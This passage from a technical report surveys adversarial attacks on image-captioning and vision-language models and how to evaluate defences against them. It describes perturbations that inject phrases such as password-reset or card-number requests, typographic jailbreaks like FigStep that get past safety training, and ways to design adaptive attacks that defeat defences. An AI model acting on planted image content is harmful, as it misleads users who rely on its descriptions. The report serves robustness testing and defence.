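loss(x, y) = −log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x, y₁) − …,

where each P is the probability that the model gives to the next token. Suppose the correct caption is "a dog", and the model gives "a" a probability of 0.5 and then "dog" a probability of 0.8. The whole caption has a probability of 0.4, so the loss is −ln(0.4), or about 0.9. If an attack lowers the probability of "dog" to 0.01, the loss rises to 5.3.

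The attacker searches for a perturbation δ within the budget:

- **Untargeted:** maximise loss(x + δ, correct caption).
- **Targeted:** minimise loss(x + δ, chosen caption).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) can be used for both targeted and untargeted attacks. An untargeted attack that makes a single reference caption less likely can still leave the model with a correct caption, because the model may write "a puppy on a couch" instead of "a dog on a sofa". Stronger tests therefore try to make several correct captions of the same photo less likely.

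*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports targeted attacks on LLaVA-1.5 using 25 COCO photos and three target captions: a web link, "Please Reset Your Password", and an insult followed by a refusal to answer. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps. With LLaVA's standard CLIP encoder, the success rate was close to 100% at perturbation budgets of both 4/255 and 8/255.

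An encoder trained to resist attacks suppressed these captions at both budgets, but the test is small. With 75 attempts per setting, the attack's true success rate could be as high as 4% even if every attempt failed, and higher if attempts on the same photo tend to fail together.

### Attacking only the image encoder

The language model in a captioning model receives the image only as vectors from the image encoder. An attacker who can control those vectors doesn't need to involve the language model at all. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested this with two objectives, where v(x) stands for the encoder's output:

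- **Untargeted:** maximise the squared distance between v(x + δ) and v(x).
- **Targeted:** minimise the squared distance between v(x + δ) and v(x′), where x′ is a photo of whatever the attacker wants the model to describe.

The untargeted attack starts from the photo plus a tiny amount of random noise. Without the noise, the distance and its gradient would both be zero, so the attack would have no direction to follow.

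The main advantage is that computing gradients through the encoder alone takes much less time and memory, because the encoder has between 1.6% and 18% of the weights in the four models tested. The largest Qwen2.5-VL model, with 72 billion parameters, uses the same encoder as the 3-billion version, so the encoder makes up less than 1% of the larger model.

Zini and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photos for 50 steps each, and a small language model judged whether the new description matched the old one or the target. These are the success rates at a budget of about 13/255:

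| Model | Encoder's share of the weights | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 93.0% | 2.0% |

The untargeted rates may be somewhat too high, since a small judge model can misclassify a change in wording as a change in meaning. But such errors can't explain a gap this large between the targeted and untargeted rates. Phi-3.5-Vision looks almost completely robust to targeted attacks and almost completely vulnerable to untargeted ones. With a budget of 51/255, which a person would probably notice, the targeted rate rose to 25.0% for Qwen and stayed at about 2% for Phi.

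The targets were random photos, so a typical attempt had to turn a dog in a meadow into something like a bedside lamp. Making a cracked phone look intact is easier. But the encoder attack can only imitate what another image shows. To get an exact sentence, such as a request to reset a password, the attacker will usually also need gradients from the language model, as in the test by Malik and colleagues.

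### LLaVA with different encoders

If the encoder is the weak point, replacing it should help. Malik and colleagues built versions of LLaVA-1.5 with different image encoders and ran two kinds of untargeted attack on 500 images from each of several datasets. The single attack used one reference caption and 100 steps of Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The ensemble attack used several reference captions, then attacked the images on which this had failed again with more precise arithmetic.

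The table shows CIDEr scores on COCO. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255.

| Encoder | Adversarial training | Clean | Single attack | Ensemble attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large | None | 121.3 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| FARE, large | CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet photos | 108.7 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet photos and labels only | 77.3 | 29.3 | 11.3 |
| AdvXL-H | Web image-text pairs, then ImageNet | 106.3 | 70.9 | 43.9 |
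| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web image-text pairs | 120.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | Web image-text pairs | 122.7 | 87.8 | 57.2 |

AdvXLCLIP-H has the best scores in every column, but it is larger than the standard CLIP encoder. AdvXLCLIP-L is the fairer comparison because it has the same architecture as CLIP. Scores for AdvXLCLIP-L and CLIP differ by one point on clean COCO photos and by more than 50 under the ensemble attack.

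A score of 53.1 is still less than half the clean score. Because it is an average, it also doesn't show whether most captions became slightly worse or half of them became completely wrong, two failures that would affect a blind user very differently.

The choice of attack also affects how the models compare. FARE keeps 60% as many points as AdvXLCLIP-L under the single attack but only 34% as many under the ensemble attack.

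Malik and colleagues attribute the good results to large-scale adversarial training on image-text pairs. The ViT-B/16 result is weak evidence for this because that encoder is smaller and had far less training data. AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H are a better comparison because they differ mainly in whether they had a final stage of training on ImageNet labels. The model with that stage scored 16 points lower on clean photos and 13 points lower under attack, so training on labels seems to discard details that captions need.

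Adding a robust encoder next to a weak one doesn't protect the model, because the attacker only has to corrupt the vectors from the weaker encoder. When Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA both CLIP and AdvXL-G, a larger relative of AdvXL-H, the clean score was 125.9, but the single attack at 8/255 lowered it to 10.9. With AdvXL-G alone, the score under the same attack was 75.6.

Attacks also transferred according to the encoder, even though every version of LLaVA had the same language model. Photos altered to fool the CLIP version lowered its score from 126.5 to 2.0, but the FARE version still scored 114.1 on them, close to its clean score of 117.9. In the other direction, photos made against FARE lowered the CLIP version to 44.9. An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a site uses may therefore do better by practising on a robust one. (Malik and colleagues fine-tuned the whole of LLaVA in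 these two tests, so the clean scores differ slightly from the table.)

### The cost to clean performance

Researchers have often assumed that a robust model must do worse on ordinary images, and the size of the drop with AdvXLCLIP-L depended on the benchmark. The drop was smallest on COCO, where it was almost zero. On Flickr30k, the CIDEr score for unaltered images fell from 79.4 with CLIP to 71.9 with AdvXLCLIP-L. On TextVQA, where the model has to read text in photos, accuracy fell from 42.9% to 39.0%.

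LLaVA also invents objects slightly more often with the robust encoders. On POPE, a test that asks whether certain objects are in a photo, its F1 score was 86.4 with CLIP, 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L and 77.1 with FARE.

AdvXLCLIP-H comes close to CLIP on Flickr30k (77.4) and TextVQA (42.3%). This shows that a developer can use a larger model to recover the performance lost in making an encoder robust. Robustness may still lower performance at a given size, since a standard encoder as large as AdvXLCLIP-H might score higher.

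Malik and colleagues also trained the rest of LLaVA on attacked images while keeping AdvXLCLIP-L fixed. On COCO, the score under the ensemble attack rose from 53.1 to 56.2, while the clean score fell from 120.3 to 112.8. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the system will be attacked. It might be worthwhile for a public upload form, but probably not for a private photo library.

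Most plausibly, a given method and dataset do impose a trade-off, and much more training data makes it milder. The developers of AdvXLCLIP have already done that training and released the weights, so anyone building a new captioning model can use them at fairly low cost.

### Adversarial fine-tuning

Most research teams can't repeat training on that scale, so they fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on attacked images instead. Each step first runs PGD to find a harmful perturbation and then adjusts the encoder to resist it. Two older methods, TeCoA from 2022 and FARE from 2024, differ in what they count as harm. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, write them as

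TeCoA: minimise over f the maximum over δ of classification loss(f(x + δ), label),

FARE: minimise over f the maximum over δ of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖².

Here f is the encoder being trained and f₀ is the original CLIP encoder. TeCoA trains the encoder to match an attacked photo of a dog to the text "a photo of a dog". FARE needs no labels, because it trains the encoder to give the attacked photo the same vector that the original CLIP encoder gives the clean photo. A developer can therefore put a FARE encoder into LLaVA without retraining anything else.

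Classification accuracy under attack is a poor guide to which encoder will protect a captioning model. Under attack at 4/255, TeCoA classified 44.3% of ImageNet photos correctly and FARE 33.3%. But when Nguyen and colleagues put the same encoders into LLaVA and attacked COCO photos at the same strength, FARE had the higher CIDEr score, 40.9 to TeCoA's 35.3.

Three encoders from 2026 try to improve on FARE:

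- **CARE**, by Nguyen and colleagues, trains a TeCoA-style encoder and a FARE-style encoder side by side, makes each imitate part of the other, and averages their weights.
- **DAFT** uses whole captions instead of labels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, combine FARE's loss with a second one, max(cos(attacked photo, wrong caption) − cos(attacked photo, right caption) + 0.2, 0). This second loss reaches zero once the right caption is ahead by 0.2. The wrong caption is always the most similar one in the batch.
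- **TRAG** changes which movements of the image vector count most. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, give more weight to directions in which CLIP's text vectors move when the text changes slightly.

In an invented example, an attack moves an image vector by 0.2 in a direction that separates "dog" from "wolf" and by 0.2 in a direction that hardly affects any text. FARE penalises both shifts equally, at 0.2² = 0.04. If TRAG weighted them by 1.5 and 0.5, the penalties would be 0.06 and 0.02, so the encoder would learn to preserve the distinction between dogs and wolves first.

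These are the CIDEr scores on COCO, each next to the FARE score from the same study:

| New encoder | Attack budget | FARE, clean | FARE, attacked | New encoder, clean | New encoder, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 103.6 | 40.5 |
| DAFT | 4/255 | 107.8 | 45.2 | 105.3 | 48.1 |
| TRAG | 2/255 | 115.7 | 70.1 | 116.2 | 73.5 |

The gains under attack are about three points at best. The rows aren't comparable with one another, because FARE's scores vary so much between studies. At 2/255, for example, it scored 70.1 in the study by Cui and colleagues and 56.9 in the one by Wang and colleagues, who trained it on COCO instead of ImageNet.

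The choice of training data matters more than a better training loss. When Wang and colleagues replaced the captions in DAFT with category labels, the average score on COCO and Flickr30k at a perturbation size of 2/255 fell from 41.5 to 26.3. In Malik and colleagues' comparison, the encoder trained on web image-text pairs scored three times as high as FARE under the ensemble attack.

Fine-tuning also partly protects retrieval models. Cui and colleagues found that an attack at 2/255 lowered a SigLIP model's image-to-text Recall@1 on COCO from 63.9% to 0.5%. Fine-tuning with TRAG raised the score under attack to 37.9% but lowered the score on clean photos to 59.7%.

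Training only the language model on attacked images can't make up for a fragile encoder. When Malik and colleagues did this with the standard CLIP encoder, the average clean score on the two captioning datasets fell from 100.3 to 54.8. The score under the ensemble attack was still zero, probably because the attack had already destroyed the information the language model needed.

### Random noise at test time

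Another defence, which takes much less computation, is to add random noise to every image before the encoder processes it. The noise can disrupt a PGD perturbation because the perturbation depends on precise pixel values, while an ordinary photo with a little noise still looks the same.

Malik and colleagues tried adding noise on LLaVA with the standard CLIP encoder. Noise raised the near-zero scores under attack to about the level of models with robust encoders and hardly changed the clean scores. It also brought the encoder's vectors for attacked photos closer to those for the clean originals, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. With their own robust model, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, so noise could improve it only slightly.

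An attacker who expects noise can prepare for it by maximising the average loss over several noisy copies:

[loss(x + δ + n₁, y) + … + loss(x + δ + n_k, y)] / k,

where each n is a fresh sample of noise. The perturbation then has to work whatever noise the site happens to add. Malik and colleagues tested this too, and the defence still helped a lot.

But they say that the benefit does not hold against fully adaptive white-box attackers. Cropping, a similar defence for multimodal judges, also lost most of its benefit once attackers accounted for it. Noise is still worth using on a site whose attackers mostly reuse altered images from elsewhere. Its benefit shouldn't count as evidence that a model is robust, because the original encoder is as fragile as before.

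Changing the prompt helped even less. Telling LLaVA that the image might contain an adversarial perturbation, or adding random text, gave only marginal gains under the ensemble attack.

### Disturbing a caption and injecting a phrase

Attack success rates for image-text models often mix up two results: the model wrote something different, or it wrote what the attacker wanted. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, measured them separately, with an attack in two stages:

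1. Optimise one image so that several open models tend to write a chosen phrase, whatever the user asks about the image.
2. Use AnyAttack, an existing neural network, to convert that image into a faint pattern, and add the pattern to an ordinary photo with a budget of 16/255.

The chosen phrases included an instruction to visit a website, a request for a card number and a false claim about an election. Liu and Lao added the patterns to seven images and asked four small open models 15 questions about each, such as "Describe this image". This gave 6,615 pairs of answers, each with one answer for the clean image and one for the altered image.

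An answer counted as disturbed if its text was less than 85% similar to the clean answer. A language model then judged whether the meaning had changed substantially and whether the answer contained anything related to the chosen phrase.

| Model | Pairs | Text disturbed | Meaning changed substantially | Any target content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,205 | 100% | 79.2% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 735 | 100% | 56.2% | 1.0% |
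| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 1,470 | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.6% |
| BLIP-2 | 2,205 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 6,615 | 66.4% | 46.6% | 0.76% |

Disturbed answers were about 88 times as common as answers with any target content. Only two answers, or 0.03%, contained the target phrase or something very close to it. In one, Qwen2.5-VL described a screenshot of Python code as a web browser and wrote out the attacker's web address. Weaker matches included an invented account number on a shipping bill when the target phrase was a request for a card number.

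The overall figure of 66.4% depends heavily on the mix of models. BLIP-2 accounted for a third of the pairs and never changed its answer, so the rate for the other three models is over 99%. Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2 resists because it compresses the image into 32 vectors before the language model receives it, or because AnyAttack removes the part of the pattern that would affect BLIP-2.

Noise of this size changed none of the 2,205 answers, which is surprising. A fault in the test, such as BLIP-2 returning empty answers, would produce the same result. Until someone attacks BLIP-2 directly, the unchanged answers are not good evidence that its design is robust.

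The text comparison also counts harmless rewording, as the Qwen2-VL row shows. The judgements about meaning are more informative, but Liu and Lao checked them only against another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, which they call a human labeller. The two models' judgements agreed fairly well on target content (Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

Liu and Lao report that injections cluster on documents and screenshots, whose normal descriptions already contain addresses and account numbers. The evidence for this is moderate. Of the 50 answers with target content, 24 came from the bill and the code screenshot, but 16 came from the dog photo and a photo of a person, and none came from the chat screenshot. The stronger matches fit the explanation better, since all came from documents or screenshots.

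Malik and colleagues' targeted attacks on captioning models had a success rate close to 100% because they optimised each photo separately against the model they were attacking. VisInject's injection rate is low because it passes a reusable image through AnyAttack, which loses most of the wording. An attacker who has the weights of the site's model and only one photo to alter should expect results closer to Malik and colleagues'.

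An altered image can lead to a harmful caption even if the caption doesn't contain the attacker's phrase. If an automatic description tells a blind user that a warning sign is a collage, it matters little whether an attacker chose the word "collage". A test should therefore report both how often captions contain the attacker's phrase and how often their meaning changes.

### Visible text in the photo

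An attacker who wants particular words in a caption can write them on the photo. In a typographic attack, the image includes readable text that misleads the model about what the image shows or contains instructions for it to follow. For example, a seller might put a "leather" sticker on a plastic bag. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights or gradients, or any special software. Liu and Lao describe such methods as requiring fewer resources and being more competitive than their own. Written text can also raise the scores that multimodal judges give.

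Liu and Lao cite two studies of attacks with high success rates. FigStep (2025) puts forbidden requests into images as text. It got past the safety training of six open models 82.5% of the time on average. HADES (2024) combines text with harmful generated pictures and small perturbations, and it succeeded 90.3% of the time on LLaVA-1.5. Both studies measured whether a model would produce harmful content, so their results show that models act on text in images, but not how often a misleading label produces a false caption.

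A good caption may quote text that appears in the image, so scoring has to distinguish quoting the text from being misled by it. "A plastic bag with a sticker that says 'leather'" is correct, while "a leather bag" is a successful attack. VisInject searches the answer for the target phrase, which works for invisible patterns, but with visible text it would count both captions as successful attacks.

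Defences designed for small perturbations probably won't help against text added to an image. Adversarial training of an encoder typically covers changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, while black letters on a white background differ from it by 255/255. Random noise weak enough to leave a photo recognisable will also leave large letters readable.

Some robust encoders might resist typographic attacks simply because they are poor at recognizing text. LLaVA answered 21.0% of TextVQA questions correctly with AdvXL-H as its encoder, compared with 42.9% with CLIP. This is a bad way to gain robustness, since blind users often need a description to find out what a label or sign says.

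A more sensible defence is to caption the photo twice, once as it is and once with all detected text blurred, and compare the captions. If "leather" appears only in the first caption and outside quotation marks, the site could ask a person to check it. This would roughly double the cost of captioning and flag many photos whose labels are accurate but can't be confirmed from the rest of the picture.

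### Commercial models

Most of these experiments used small open models, and there is much less evidence about commercial models. Liu and Lao uploaded their most successful altered screenshot to GPT-4o once, by hand. The model mentioned distortion in the image, read the Python code correctly and didn't write the web address. They didn't keep the transcript. HADES succeeded 71.6% of the time on Gemini Pro Vision, which is even older than GPT-4o.

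For newer models, the best evidence comes from tasks related to captioning. Perturbations created using an open Qwen model barely changed the ratings GPT-5 gave as a judge. But Vis-Poison usually misled GPT-5.4 by editing what a photo showed.

Invisible perturbations made using small open models are therefore probably a minor threat to current commercial captioning services, at least when attackers can't test their images on the service first. Edits to the visible content are a more serious threat. Neither a robust encoder nor added noise would stop them, because the model describes the edited photo correctly.

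## How to run and report adversarial tests

A benchmark author can add adversarial tests to a captioning or retrieval benchmark in six steps:

1. State the threat model.
2. Test harmless changes, optimised inputs and malicious content separately.
3. Ask people to confirm that the harmless changes keep the meaning.
4. Make the attacks stronger until the scores stop falling.
5. Design attacks for the specific defence.
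6. Report clean and attacked scores side by side.

Much of this procedure comes from Carlini, Athalye and colleagues' *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, written mainly with image classifiers in mind. They call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defence could pass every item.

### State the threat model

A threat model makes a claim about robustness testable. For example, a shop might claim that a seller who knows its encoder can't get a photo into first place for an unrelated query by changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. A single counterexample would refute this, but not a claim that the shop's search is "robust", because that doesn't specify an attacker.

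A report should list the attacker's knowledge of the model and knowledge of the defence on separate lines. In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) defend models by rewording the user's question, splitting it into smaller questions and combining the answers. They assume a white-box attacker with the model's weights, but their diagram shows an attack on the original question, before any rewording. Readers can't tell from "white-box" alone whether the attacker prepared for the rewording.

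*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) defines its attackers more clearly. The adaptive attacker knows the defence's prompts and decision rules and can query the defended system for up to 10 rounds, but has no access to weights or gradients. The non-adaptive attacker knows nothing about the defence.

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The system's owner may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work the secret out by querying the system. Random noise drawn anew for each image meets both conditions. Which encoder a shop uses is a much weaker secret, because replacing the encoder means re-encoding the whole collection.

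Carlini and colleagues agree with critics that pixel budgets match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails under a small budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. This argument is convincing when the realistic attacker has the same access to the model, but less so when the attacker lacks the weights, since photos optimised on an open Qwen model barely changed GPT-5's ratings. A white-box pixel test therefore measures a model's fragility well but gives a poor estimate of how often real attacks succeed. A benchmark should also include attacks with no pixel limit, such as a false label pasted across the photo.

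### Test three kinds of input separately

Harmless changes, such as slight crops, recompression and rewording, leave the correct output the same. The test measures how often the model's output becomes wrong.

Optimised inputs also leave the correct output unchanged, but a program searches for the change that does the most damage. Random testing can't replace this search, because it can easily miss rare failures that an attacker would find.

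Malicious content, such as false labels, misleading photos and planted instructions, needs its own scoring rule because it can change the correct output. For example, the correct caption for an image containing a false label may quote that label.

Averaging the three results would hide the differences between them. A model that gets 90% of captions right after harmless changes, 10% after optimised changes and 80% with false labels averages 60%, which doesn't match its accuracy on any of the three tests.

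Automatic checks can't fully establish that a change leaves the correct answer the same. In *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models*, Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) altered images by up to 8/255 and also changed the questions about them, to change the model's answer. To preserve the questions' meaning, they used BERTScore, which compares texts through the vectors of their words, and a language model's estimate of how natural the text is. But "How many dogs are on the sofa?" and "How many dogs are near the sofa?" are both natural and very similar, and their correct answers can differ. When they do, a model that answers both correctly would appear to have been fooled by the attack.

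It makes sense to show people a sample of perhaps 200 altered inputs of each type, mixed with unaltered ones. If they find that 5% of the alterations changed the meaning, faulty test items could account for up to 5 percentage points of the failure rate.

The people who label outputs need checking too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of how well language models judge attacks, describes a decent method. Paid labellers had to pass a quiz of 10 examples before starting. The researchers then reviewed 90 of their assignments and found 95% agreement on whether an output was harmful.

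### Raise the strength of the attack

A model's score under attack is only an upper limit on its robustness, because a stronger attack might lower it further. Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA with FARE, a CLIP encoder fine-tuned to resist attacks, on COCO and Flickr30k. Its average CIDEr score was 87.6 on clean images, 39.0 under a single attack and 13.0 under an ensemble of attacks, with the same budget of 8/255 for both. Someone who ran only the single attack would conclude that the model keeps 45% of its clean score, when it keeps at most 15%.

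Image classification had the same problem on a larger scale. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, and one is a black-box attack that uses up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

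Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers. All but two were less accurate under attack than their papers reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. It was built for classifiers, so captioning and retrieval need their own ensembles of attacks.

Standard attacks can fail for technical reasons that have little to do with robustness. If a classifier gives the right label a probability extremely close to 1, the computer may round the gradient to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a model for which this happened at almost every pixel. Dividing the model's raw outputs by a constant made the attack much more effective without changing the predicted labels.

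Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that can catch such failures:

- Doubling the number of steps should hardly change the success rate.
- An attack with many small steps should beat one with a single large step.
- A larger budget should never make the attack less successful.
- An attack that uses gradients should beat random noise and black-box attacks.
- With a very large budget, the model should do no better than guessing.

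The last check is justified because an attacker with a budget of 127.5/255 can turn every picture into the same grey rectangle, which contains no information about the original.

*ATAC* (2025), a defence for CLIP, failed this check under a standard attack. Its average accuracy on six datasets rose from 81.4% at 4/255 to 88.7% at 127.5/255. The larger limit lets an attacker turn any image plain grey, which would have reduced the model to guessing, so the attack must have missed much better options. The paper suggests, plausibly, that the standard attack pushes the image's vector directly away from the correct label, and the defence can push it back along the same path.

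Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, report a similar pattern for another CLIP defence. Its accuracy was 58.5% at an attack budget of 1/255, 61.0% at 4/255 and 59.8% at 16/255, while the best rival's fell from 55.9% to 13.3%. They attribute the slightly lower accuracy at 1/255 to weak attacks being harder to detect. But an attacker with a budget of 16/255 can also use any change allowed at 1/255, so the worst-case accuracy at 16/255 can't be above 58.5%. The flat curve is a good reason to try other attacks, though it doesn't prove that the defence is weak.

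Stronger tests take more compute, which is a fair objection for a small research group to raise. Staged attacks like Malik and colleagues' ensemble help, because the slower attack runs only on images that survived the faster one. If the faster attack breaks the captions of 400 out of 500 images, the slower one has to run on only 100. An author can save more compute by checking the effect of doubling the steps on about 50 of the surviving images.

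### Attack the defence itself

Testing a defence with attacks designed for an undefended model can make it look much stronger than it is. The defence ATAC makes five flipped or rotated copies of an image and compares their vectors with the original's. If the differences point in nearly the same direction, it treats the image as attacked and shifts the original's vector in that direction.

The paper tested two adaptive attacks. One keeps the differences scattered, so that ATAC doesn't correct the image. The other lines them up on purpose, so that ATAC applies a correction that leads to the wrong answer. These are the average accuracies on six datasets, which differ partly from the six used for the large-budget test:

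| Images | Accuracy with ATAC |
|---|---|
| Clean | 57.3% |
| Standard PGD, 4/255 | 76.7% |
| Attack that avoids the correction, 4/255 | 24.3% |
| Attack that exploits the correction, 4/255 | 7.2% |

The second row is already suspicious because a defence shouldn't make attacked images easier to classify than clean ones. The adaptive attacks took about 0.65 seconds per image, so testing 500 images would take less than six minutes. Attacks on a large captioning model take longer, but computing time is a poor excuse for skipping adaptive tests of a small encoder.

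*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in defences for language models. It tested 12 defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Its adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Developers disagree about whether non-adaptive tests are worth reporting. Carlini and colleagues consider them of very limited use. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google, calls them a useful baseline but warns that they often leave out how a resourceful attacker adapts. Malik, Aremu and colleagues made their images without taking the ReACT-CLIP defence into account, and argue that real attackers may have the public model without knowing about the defence. That is realistic for altered images that people copy from elsewhere. A benchmark can report this case separately,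 but not as the main result, because sellers who test their uploads on the live site can adapt to what they observe.

To design an adaptive attack, the tester finds the rule the defence uses and adds it to the attacker's goal. For example, *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) describes a defence for captioning models that makes ten cropped, masked, blurred or compressed copies of each photo. If the copies' vectors are similar enough to the original's, the system treats the photo as clean and skips the remaining checks. The evaluation uses three existing attacks, one of which already accounts for cropping.

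An attack designed for VALD could maximise

loss(altered photo, correct caption) + λ × average similarity between the altered photo and its ten copies.

The first part makes the caption wrong, and the second helps the photo pass the check. The tester increases λ until most photos pass, then tests whether the captions are still wrong. This attack might fail, since a vector that is stable under ten changes may be hard to corrupt. Such a failure would be much better evidence for the defence than the failure of an attack that ignores the check.

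Another objection is that developers will train their models to resist only the attacks in the benchmark. This is a real risk, since NegCLIP was much better at resisting false captions selected to fool CLIP than those selected to fool NegCLIP itself. Carlini and colleagues advise against testing a model only with the attack used to train it. A benchmark can also keep one or two attacks private and replace them regularly. These should work differently from the public ones, because a second, nearly identical version of PGD adds little to the test.

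### Choose a scorer that the attack can't fool

An attack that fools a captioning model may also fool the metric used to score its captions. Suppose an attacker alters a photo of a dog so that CLIP gives it almost the same vector as a photo of a lamp. A captioning model with a CLIP encoder then writes "a lamp on a table". If the tester computes CLIPScore from the altered photo, the caption gets a high score because the metric uses the same misleading vector. The test would wrongly record that the model had resisted the attack. The tester should therefore score the caption against the original photo, using a metric that doesn't use the same encoder as the captioning model or the attack.

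CIDEr avoids this problem because it doesn't use the image, but it can make attacks look more successful than they are. Malik and colleagues' ensemble stops attacking a photo once its caption scores low enough, and some captions may score that low because they use unusual words, even though they are correct. This probably doesn't explain a fall from 39.0 to 13.0, but people would have to read the captions to find out how much it contributes.

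Model judges can handle different wordings, but they make more mistakes on attacked outputs than on ordinary ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four model judges with human labels on 6,642 outputs from attacks meant to make language models produce harmful text. The judges agreed with the human labels only slightly more often than a coin flip would. This is partly because the sample included only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful. The judges would probably do much better on all outputs, most of which are obvious refusals. But researchers calculate attack success rates by counting flagged outputs, so mistakes in this group can change those rates a lot.

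In one test, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. This attack tries many versions of each request, so it has many chances to find an output that the judge wrongly flags. The researchers also found that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong verdict, so a majority vote isn't enough. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

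*A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that people confirm. Testers should also check some outputs that the judge didn't flag:

success rate = f × p + (1 − f) × m,

where f is the share of outputs that the judge flags, p is its precision, and m is the share of unflagged outputs in which it missed a successful attack.

Suppose a judge flags 200 of 500 attacked captions (40%) as wrong. People check 100 of the flagged captions and confirm 70, then check 100 of the unflagged captions and find 5 errors that the judge missed. The corrected rate is 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.31, or 31%. Its 95% confidence interval is about 5.2 points either way, compared with 4.1 if people had checked all 500. Spot checks require 300 fewer human judgements but make the estimate slightly less precise.

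### A hypothetical test of a product search

This example uses an invented shop and invented results. Sellers upload product photos, shoppers search for them with text, and a captioning model writes descriptions for blind shoppers. The shop compresses every upload, which may remove some small perturbations.

The attacker is a seller who wants either to make a photo rank first for a query it doesn't match or to get a false claim into its description. The seller knows both models and the compression method, but can change only that photo. The budget is 8/255 for optimised photos, with no limit for visible labels.

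The test uses 500 queries, each with a known correct product, and 500 photos for the captioning model. For each query, the testers optimise one unrelated photo and add it to the collection without any of the other optimised photos. They optimise it on rewordings of the query and test it on the actual query, so the attack can't depend on the exact words.

If a share r of n independent attempts succeeds, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

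r ± 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n).

The 95% margin of error for an attack success rate of 50% on 500 images is 1.96 × √(0.25/500), or about 4.4 points either way. Halving this margin takes four times as many images. The formula doesn't work for a rate of zero, but if no attack succeeds in 500 attempts, the true rate could still be about 0.6%.

The attempts also need to be independent. If the testers optimised a single hub photo and tried it on all 500 queries, the interval would apply only to that photo. Another hub photo could succeed much more or less often, so they would have to test several.

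Several attacks on the same photo count as one result, the worst one. Suppose attack A breaks the captions for 30% of the photos and attack B breaks them for 25%. An attacker who can choose between the two succeeds on 55% of the photos if A and B break different ones, but on only 30% if B works only where A does. The rates for A and B are the same in both cases, so Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each input before averaging.

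The same rule applies to harmless changes, but the number of versions has to be fixed. If each of five changes independently breaks 3% of the captions, about 14% of the photos will have at least one broken caption. A test with 20 versions would make the same model look much worse.

The scorecard could look like this, with all captions judged by people:

| Condition | Correct product first | Seller's photo first | Correct caption | False claim in caption |
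|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70% ± 4.0 | 0% | 92% ± 2.4 | 0% |
| Harmless changes, worst of five | 61% ± 4.3 | – | 86% ± 3.0 | – |
| Optimised photo, standard attacks | 52% ± 4.4 | 24% ± 3.7 | 50% ± 4.4 | 9% ± 2.5 |
| Optimised photo, worst case with adaptive attacks | 38% ± 4.3 | 45% ± 4.4 | 12% ± 2.8 | 31% ± 4.1 |
| False label on the photo | 67% ± 4.1 | 6% ± 2.1 | 64% ± 4.2 | 33% ± 4.1 |

In the clean row, the collection includes the seller's unaltered photo. This control shows that the photo doesn't rank first without an attack.

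In this example, compression gives much less protection once the attacker accounts for it. A written label gets a false claim into the caption about as often as the best optimised attack, and it takes no technical skill. The shop should probably deal with labels first, although a ranking based only on correct captions would give them lower priority.

The rest of the page should give the details that another team needs to repeat the test:

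- the model versions, the budget, and the number of steps and queries
- the effect of doubling the steps
- the share of harmless changes that people rejected
- the scorer and its error rates, if people didn't judge everything
- the computing time

The five rows require 4,500 captions, 2,500 of them from the harmless changes. At 30 seconds per caption, one person would need 37.5 hours to check them. Using a model judge and checking 200 captions per row by hand would reduce that to a little over eight hours, but the intervals would be somewhat wider.

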